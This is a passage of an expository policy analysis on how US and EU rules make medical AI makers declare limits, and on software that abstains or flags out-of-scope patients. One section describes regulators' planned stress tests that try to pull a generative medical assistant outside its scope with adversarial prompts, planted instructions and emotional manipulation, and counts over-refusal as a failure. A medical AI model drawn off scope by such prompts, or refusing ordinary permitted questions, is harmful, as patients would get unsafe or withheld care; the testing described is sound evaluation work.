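The FDA recommends that makers report the share of cases their check rejects, examine those cases, and recalculate the results as if the model had gotten them all wrong. The strict app's accuracy then falls to 86.5%, below that of the lenient one. The recalculation is deliberately pessimistic, since the model would have classified about 40 of the 80 rejected cases correctly, but it prevents makers from improving their reported accuracy by rejecting difficult patients.

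FDA's example concerns image quality, but the same reasoning applies to a confidence threshold or a novelty score. In either case, a label needs to give coverage as well as accuracy on the answered cases.

The draft also gives makers a reason to build checks into their software. FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, including when the risk comes from poor performance in some of the intended patients. A maker might then have to redesign the product or narrow its intended use. FDA does not say that the software must abstain automatically. Makers can also show a warning on the screen when the user needs it, instead of leaving it in a manual.

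FDA encourages makers to monitor performance and the mix of patients and inputs for changes after a product goes on sale. It generally does not require a monitoring plan in applications that rely on similarity to an existing device, the most common route to market, although it can require one for particular types of product. Monitoring could reveal that a clinic's photographs had changed, but it would not stop the model from analyzing the first photograph from a new camera.

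### Generative AI and the scope of a conversation

A program that accepts any question has no equivalent of a list of compatible cameras. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

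The paper outlines tests of what a product does, in addition to what its maker writes about it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy, lists ten areas for testing. Three concern safety and bear directly on abstention:

- **Scope maintenance and boundary adherence.** Testers would try to draw the product outside its intended scope with adversarial prompts, planted instructions and emotional manipulation, or through a long conversation that gradually changes subject. A product that refuses too much also fails.
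- **Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral.** False confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.
- **Recognizing and escalating emergencies.** Sending too many people to emergency care counts against a product, as does sending too few.

Over-refusal counts as a failure, so the eye clinic's assistant could not pass by refusing every question. A fair test would include the questions about the tax return and the unnamed tablets, as well as a patient's question about whether she can drive home after pupil-widening drops.

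The tests would apply to the finished product. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that testing the underlying language model alone is unlikely to be enough, because the maker's prompts, filters, reference material and user interface all affect the answers. A language model that abstains when it should in one product may fail to do so in another.

FDA is considering asking for more evidence when a product acts more independently or when a wrong answer could do more harm. According to Innolitics, adding a standard disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" to an answer that directs the patient to do something would not turn the advice into information or make the product count as less independent.

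Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as medical devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a product with the care patients would get without it, such as a delayed specialist review. That comparison could favor answering more cases instead of abstaining where specialists are scarce.

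The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027, but the final version may take years. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on medical AI in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

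### Out-of-scope uses in health records

Many hospitals get predictive models through their health-records software, as they did with Epic's sepsis warning. The US Department of Health and Human Services certifies such software under a separate program. A 2024 rule called HTI-1 added requirements for predictive models that developers of certified software supply as part of their products. The rule does not directly bind companies that sell hospitals separate AI products.

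Since January 2025, developers' software has had to let certain users see plain-language information about each model under 31 headings. The headings include the intended patients and users, the criteria for including people in the training data, how well those people represent different demographic groups, and how relevant the data are to the setting where the model will run.

One group of headings, "cautioned out-of-scope use", requires the developer to describe the tasks, situations or populations for which users should be wary of applying the model, along with known risks and limitations. For a sepsis model, these populations might include children or patients who have just had surgery. The rule requires the software to display these cautions, but not to check whether one applies to the current patient, even though the patient's age is already in the record.

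Developers also have to describe any external validation. If they have no information about it, they can say so, and a hospital then at least knows that it may be the first to find out how the model performs elsewhere.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements for AI models as part of HTI-5, a much broader reduction in its certification rules. Such a proposal does not change a regulation until the department issues a final rule.

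### European rules for medical devices

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 to companies that sell medical devices, including software, in the EU. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, with the indications, contraindications, target patients and intended users. They must also give the device's performance characteristics, remaining risks and limitations of use. In its advertising, a maker may not suggest uses outside the stated purpose.

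These rules are not specific to AI, so the regulation does not require the instructions to describe training data or the makeup of a test population. A phrase as broad as "adults with diabetes" could satisfy the requirement to name target patients.

However, the regulation ranks the ways a maker may deal with a risk. Makers must first reduce risks through safe design, then take protective measures such as alarms where appropriate, and then provide warnings and training. If blurred photographs are known to cause missed disease and the software can measure blur, the maker would probably struggle to justify relying on a warning in the manual. The argument is weaker for the rare eye disease, because nobody knows how to build a reliable detector for it.

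*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate AI systems that carry out tasks, distinguishes the regulation's legally binding duties from the non-binding guidance of the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group. That guidance explains how the regulation and the newer AI Act work together for medical software.

### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act regulates AI in many industries and places its strictest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software.

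Article 13 requires providers, the Act's term for makers, to include in the instructions for use the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known and foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must also describe performance for specific groups of people and give specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training and test data. A new camera is a foreseeable circumstance for an eye-screening program, so a provider could not easily leave cameras out just because it had tested only one.

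Article 15 requires the system itself to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Recital 75, part of the Act's introductory text, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when a system is outside "certain predetermined boundaries". This describes abstention well, but recitals help people interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

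The Act also requires deployers, such as clinics, to take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A European clinic that knowingly ran an adults-only model on a nine-year-old could therefore breach the Act, whereas American device law leaves that decision to the doctor.

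These high-risk duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and emergency patient triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so their makers got an extra year beyond the original date of August 2027.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on July 24, 2026. According to the regulation's title, it amends the AI Act and the laws on aviation safety and machinery. The title does not list the Medical Device Regulation, so a maker's existing duties under that law continue during the delay. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where most high-risk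 duties do not apply directly.

### The wording compared

The table compares the main phrases and gives the status of each text in December 2026. The last column is about detecting individual cases, not monitoring a product's average performance.

| Text | Who is bound | Wording on population, inputs or limits | Status | Must the product detect outside cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Device makers | Directions for using a device "safely and for the purposes for which it is intended" | In force | No |
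| FDA special controls for retinal software | Makers of that software | The tested patient population, and a warning against screening for other diseases | In force | No |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Nobody | "all known limitations" | Draft; priority for fiscal 2027 | No, but disclosure alone may not control a risk |
| FDA paper on generative AI | Nobody | "scope maintenance and boundary adherence" | Discussion paper | Not required; tests under discussion would measure it |
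| HTI-1 | Developers of certified health-records software | Populations "where a user is cautioned against applying the intervention" | Applied from January 2025; repeal proposed December 2025 | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | "indications, contra-indications, the patient target group or groups" | In force | Not by name, but safe design comes before warnings |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk AI | Performance for "specific persons or groups of persons", "when appropriate" | Applies to devices from August 2028 | No |
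| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Applies to devices from August 2028 | Not by name; a fail-safe is one option |

Small differences in wording can change what a clinic learns. A maker that lists "all known limitations" has less to report if it has done less testing. The AI Act's requirement to declare "known and foreseeable" circumstances is harder to avoid, because a maker has to think about conditions it never tested. HTI-1 is the most explicit about populations outside the intended use, but it covers only one of the ways models reach hospitals.

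These declarations can cover three of the five eye patients: the child, the patient photographed with an untested camera and the patient whose photograph is blurred. For the borderline adult, the most useful declaration is the model's accuracy in mild disease, which FDA's draft recommends reporting separately. The woman with the rare disease gets only a warning, and neither she nor the nurse knows it applies to her.

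## Whether a written limit is enough

Since the law mostly asks makers to declare their limits, protecting the nine-year-old depends on people. The argument that a label protects her is a chain of five claims:

1. The maker knows which population it validated the model on.
2. The maker states this in the label.
3. Somebody at the clinic reads the label.
4. That person can tell whether the patient fits.
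5. The clinic acts on the answer, even if that means going without the model.

A single broken link can leave a patient unprotected. If each link held for 90% of patients, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%.

A label works best when the problem is an untested camera, because the maker knows which cameras it tested and any nurse can read the name on the machine.

### What makers disclose

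Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, went through the FDA's public records for all 903 AI devices on the agency's list in August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 55.9% |
| None, according to the record | 218 | 24.1% |
| Not stated | 180 | 19.9% |

Selling a device without such a study is often legal. Of the 903 devices, 877 reached the market by the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which does not always require clinical testing. A maker that has done no clinical study may have no validated population to declare.

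When makers did report a study, readers often could not tell whom it covered. Of the 505 records with a study, 145 had information on subgroups by sex and 117 on subgroups by age. A clinic looking for a device's performance by age would therefore have found something for about one in eight of the 903 devices. Only 183 records gave a sensitivity, often without a clear description of the patients. The published subgroup counts do not cover other characteristics, such as race or type of equipment.

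These figures describe the FDA's public records, not the product manuals, and some makers may tell their customers more. The study is therefore better evidence of what a hospital can learn before buying a device than of what a nurse can look up afterward.

The 2026 census *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives its main result in its title. It covers devices authorized through December 5, 2025. The researchers may have missed some studies, because they relied on automated searches and on trial registrations linked from FDA pages. A label also doesn't require an outcome study, since a maker can fully describe a device's validated population and measured accuracy without knowing whether patients end up healthier.

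### Missing studies and recalls

If missing validation leads to harm, devices without clinical studies should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy group, reports their results. Of 950 devices, 60 accounted for 182 recall events, and devices without validation had more recalls per device. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recall events.

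In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. They added problem reports from an FDA database and makers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose records had no information either way.

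That threefold difference shrinks once other differences between the devices are taken into account. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate these chances of a recall within a year:

| Clinical study | Estimated chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 3.7% | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| None | 4.9% | 1.6% to 16.8% |
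| Not stated | 5.4% | 1.6% to 19.2% |

The intervals overlap almost completely. The type of product mattered more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices, perhaps because hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information about studies is associated with a higher risk of recall, but they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

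The same data provide weak evidence about use outside a product's declared limits. Thirty-one devices had reports of "usage" problems, which include failures to use software as its maker expected. Makers had recalled 12 of those 31, or 39%, compared with 3.6% of the rest. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when clinics use a device in settings unlike the original ones. But the category is broad, and the figures don't show how many reports involved the wrong patients or equipment. Part of the link may also be circular, since a safety notice is a maker's announcement that it is correcting something.

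Recalls would be a poor measure of this danger even with better data, because a maker can't correct a fault until somebody notices it. If a model misses disease in a group it was never tested on, those patients are wrongly reassured, and the clinic may not know there is an error to report.

### Reading the label and recognizing the patient

Paragon Health Institute doubts that doctors would check a description of a device's data for every patient, given how often they neglect drug labels. It cites a 2018 trade-press column about drug labels, which is weak evidence of how doctors treat AI product labels.

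A written limit can fail even if nobody is careless. The manager who buys the software may read the label, while the nurse who photographs a child two years later may never have seen it. IDx-DR's exclusions, which include pregnancy, floaters and past laser treatment, protect patients only if somebody turns them into questions that staff ask at every visit.

A careful reader can still misjudge whether a patient fits the validated population. Paragon mainly argues that a description of the people in a dataset leaves out much of what affects an image model. A dataset can be diverse in age, sex and race while its images all look much alike, so a patient from a well-represented group may have an image unlike any in the dataset. In a heart ultrasound, for example, the angle the operator chooses affects the measured blood speed and heart wall thickness, but a table of patients' ages and races would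 not reveal an unusual angle.

Acting on the information is difficult too. A label showing that 3 of 900 trial participants were over 85 gives the doctor of an 87-year-old woman a reason for doubt, but no rule for deciding whether to use the model. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a neutral abstention message suggests that clear instructions don't settle the matter either. Staff at a clinic may also read the label correctly and still run the model because the nearest specialist has a ten-week waiting list.

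### Digital Similarity Analysis

In 2026 Paragon proposed having software make the comparison for each patient. The idea extends "selective deployment", which Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu put forward in the journal *Bioethics* in 2024. They argue that doctors should sometimes use a model for groups where it works well and withhold it from those where it would probably perform badly or unpredictably.

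One of their examples is a model that predicts the course of breast cancer and was trained only on data from women. Collecting enough data on men, who rarely get the disease, would delay the model's benefits to women, but using it on men right away could harm them. Selective deployment means using it only for women.

Researchers found a skin-disease model harder to judge because it gave more false alarms for people with darker skin, but those alarms would also send more of these people to specialists.

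Paragon accepts the principle but thinks that group membership is too crude a test, because a model may work well for some members of a group that its training data lacked. Its alternative, Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA), would work like this:

1. Before using the device, the clinic uploads the patient's image to a secure server run by the maker or an outside vendor.
2. Software measures how similar the image is to the training data as a whole, and what share of the training images are highly similar to it.
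3. It also measures how similar the image is to the test data as a whole, and how close the single best match among the test images is.
4. It combines the four results into one score, giving more weight to the test data.
5. If the image is an outlier, the doctor gets an alert and can forgo the device, arrange a second check of its result, or use it and trust the result less.

Paragon states that an alert would mean only that images of this kind were scarce in the data, not that an error was likely.

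DSA gives the test data more weight, which is a good idea. Most novelty scores use the training data as their reference. If the eye-screening model's training data included children but its test data did not, DSA might detect that no test image looked like a child's photograph.

The paper reports no test of the method, however, and Paragon acknowledges that experiments are still needed to determine how dissimilar an image must be to justify an alert.

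### What existing detectors suggest about DSA

DSA would be a novelty detector, so the record of other detectors offers some guidance. Most use features that the medical network itself has learned. Paragon avoids this because makers would have to reveal trade secrets and each device would need its own version. It suggests general-purpose image measures instead. One is the structural similarity index, which engineers developed to compare a compressed picture with the original. Another, SIFT, looks for one picture's features in a second picture, whatever their size or rotation.

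Such measures are good at recognizing the same picture or object twice. An eye clinic has a different problem because healthy retinas differ in their blood vessel patterns, while a retina with a rare disease may look healthy except for one small spot. A score built from these measures would probably respond more to the camera, lighting and framing than to the disease.

Paragon expects DSA to be especially helpful with differences between machines. That fits Gutbrod and colleagues' results on tissue slides, where the best detector spotted unfamiliar scanners and stains far more reliably than unfamiliar tumors. But Wong and colleagues' fetal ultrasound tests showed that a different machine doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

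Searching for the single best match can fail if even one badly blurred photograph slipped into the test data, because other blurred photographs could match it and look familiar. The best match also tends to get closer as the test set grows, because there are more images to match. A cutoff that suits a device tested on 800 images may be too lenient for one tested on 80,000. Paragon calls for makers or vendors to offer DSA as standard software, but each device would probably need its own cutoff.

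DSA also compares only images, so it could accept the nine-year-old if her retina looked like an adult's, whereas an age check would exclude her. When unfamiliar patients are rare, most of DSA's alerts would be false, as they are for any detector of ordinary accuracy.

Paragon offers three responses: forgoing the device, arranging a second check, or trusting the result less. The last is the hardest to follow because, unlike the other two, it isn't a definite action. Suppose the device is right 95% of the time on familiar images and DSA marks a photograph as an outlier. The device might be right about such photographs 94% of the time or 60%, and the doctor can't tell which from the score.

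### Certification and disclosure compared

Paragon presents DSA as an alternative to three other approaches. The last column of this table is not Paragon's assessment but follows from what each approach measures:

| Approach | How it works | Paragon's main objections | What a clinic could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party certification | An independent body tests the device on its own labeled cases | Expensive, soon out of date, and not about the individual patient | Error rates, including those of any group with enough cases |
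| Training-data assessment | A consultant rates the size, sources and variety of the data | Diverse patients can still have similar images | Which groups, sites and machines are missing |
| Review by the doctor | The doctor compares each patient with the maker's description of the data | Doctors may not read it, and makers may leave things out | Whether a patient's recorded traits are missing from the data |
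| DSA | Software compares each image with the training and test images | – | Whether an image is unusual |

The objection about cost is fair, because a certifying body needs images from many kinds of patients and machines, and experts to label them. Priye and colleagues calculate that certifying fifty groups separately can take more than 20,000 answered cases. Paragon worries that rural hospitals could not afford devices that carry such costs. A certificate also describes one version of a device, and a software update can change the model.

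But labeled cases are also the only direct way to measure an error rate. DSA could flag a photograph as unusual for a clinic, but finding out whether the model gets such photographs wrong would still require correct diagnoses for many of them. Paragon lists independence from real-world data among DSA's advantages, yet it suggests testing the method in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves 9.1 million people at 1,380 facilities, because of the data available there. That test would also need labels, and it would include almost no children.

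Certification and DSA would be more useful together. If a third of a device's alerts came from one new camera, a certifying body would know to collect images from that camera next.

Paragon also objects to compulsory disclosure. It argues that makers regard training data as valuable property, and that some withhold descriptions of it because critics could shame them for a lack of diversity. The data would stay secret under DSA. A hospital that received no alert would have to trust that the software had compared the image with the right data and used a sensible cutoff. A published table of the ages and cameras in the test data would let outsiders find some of the gaps themselves.

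### Privacy and cost

DSA would send every patient's image out of the clinic, including those of the large majority who would get no alert. Paragon says the servers should comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. But the reference images also came from patients, and a maker that used an outside vendor would need the right to share them with the vendor.

The scores could also reveal that a person had probably been a patient at one of the test sites. Someone with a copy of that person's scan could submit it and see whether it matched a test image almost perfectly. Returning only "alert" or "no alert" would make this harder.

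Paragon predicts that standardized software will be affordable because many clinics would share the development cost, but sharing wouldn't reduce the cost of following up on alerts. A large hospital can ask its own ophthalmologist for a second opinion, while a rural clinic may have to send the patient to another town. DSA could therefore cost the most per alert at the clinics Paragon is most meant to help.

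Paragon also argues that DSA would not need FDA approval, because it checks whether a device is suitable and doesn't perform the medical task. The FDA might disagree if a maker built DSA into its product, since the product's measured accuracy would then depend on which cases DSA rejects.

### Who answers for a failure

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups were commenting in October 2026 on the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI.

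The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and health systems, asked the FDA in its comments to judge products on their performance "under defined intended-use conditions". It also wants evaluations to identify where a system is unreliable. This is a reasonable way to test a product, but someone still has to keep it within those conditions once it is in use.

The two sides had already disagreed over who should monitor AI devices after sale. MedTech Dive reports that the American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to set monitoring requirements for makers. It argued that hospitals struggle to spot flaws in systems whose workings they can't see, and that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, replied that existing quality rules were robust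 and that duplicating them could harm patients and innovation.

A "locked" model, which doesn't change by itself, can still become less accurate when patients or their care change. Improvements in heart surgery, for example, probably made EuroSCORE overstate the risk. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that locked models may not need monitoring, but that argument doesn't account for such changes.

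Doctors also fear that they alone will be blamed. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, on a federal rule against discrimination in health care. If an algorithm discriminates against a patient, Ehrenfeld said, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". He was interpreting that rule, and his comment doesn't cover the law on wrong diagnoses in general.

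The FDA can settle only part of the dispute. It can require makers to test and monitor their products, but American courts decide most claims for damages, largely under state law. RAPS reports that the agency's advisers on generative AI debated whether accountability was a matter for the FDA, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

One sensible approach is to ask who could most easily have prevented a particular error. If a clinic runs an adults-only model on a nine-year-old girl, its staff knew her age and had the label, but the maker could easily have had the software check her date of birth. If a model gives more false alarms in a group that the maker never tested, as the Chinese-trained program did among Aboriginal Australians, a clinic would struggle to discover this alone. When the model correctly reports no retinopathy in the woman with the rare disease, neither the maker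 nor the nurse could easily have known that she needed a different test.

Paragon says offering a tool like DSA would demonstrate a maker's good faith. A log of its alerts would also show how often the product was used on patients unlike those in its data, and which alerts a doctor had overridden. That would make it harder for either the maker or the doctor to claim later that they hadn't known. If most alerts are false, doctors will override many of them for good reason, and each override could still count against them when the model turns out to be wrong.
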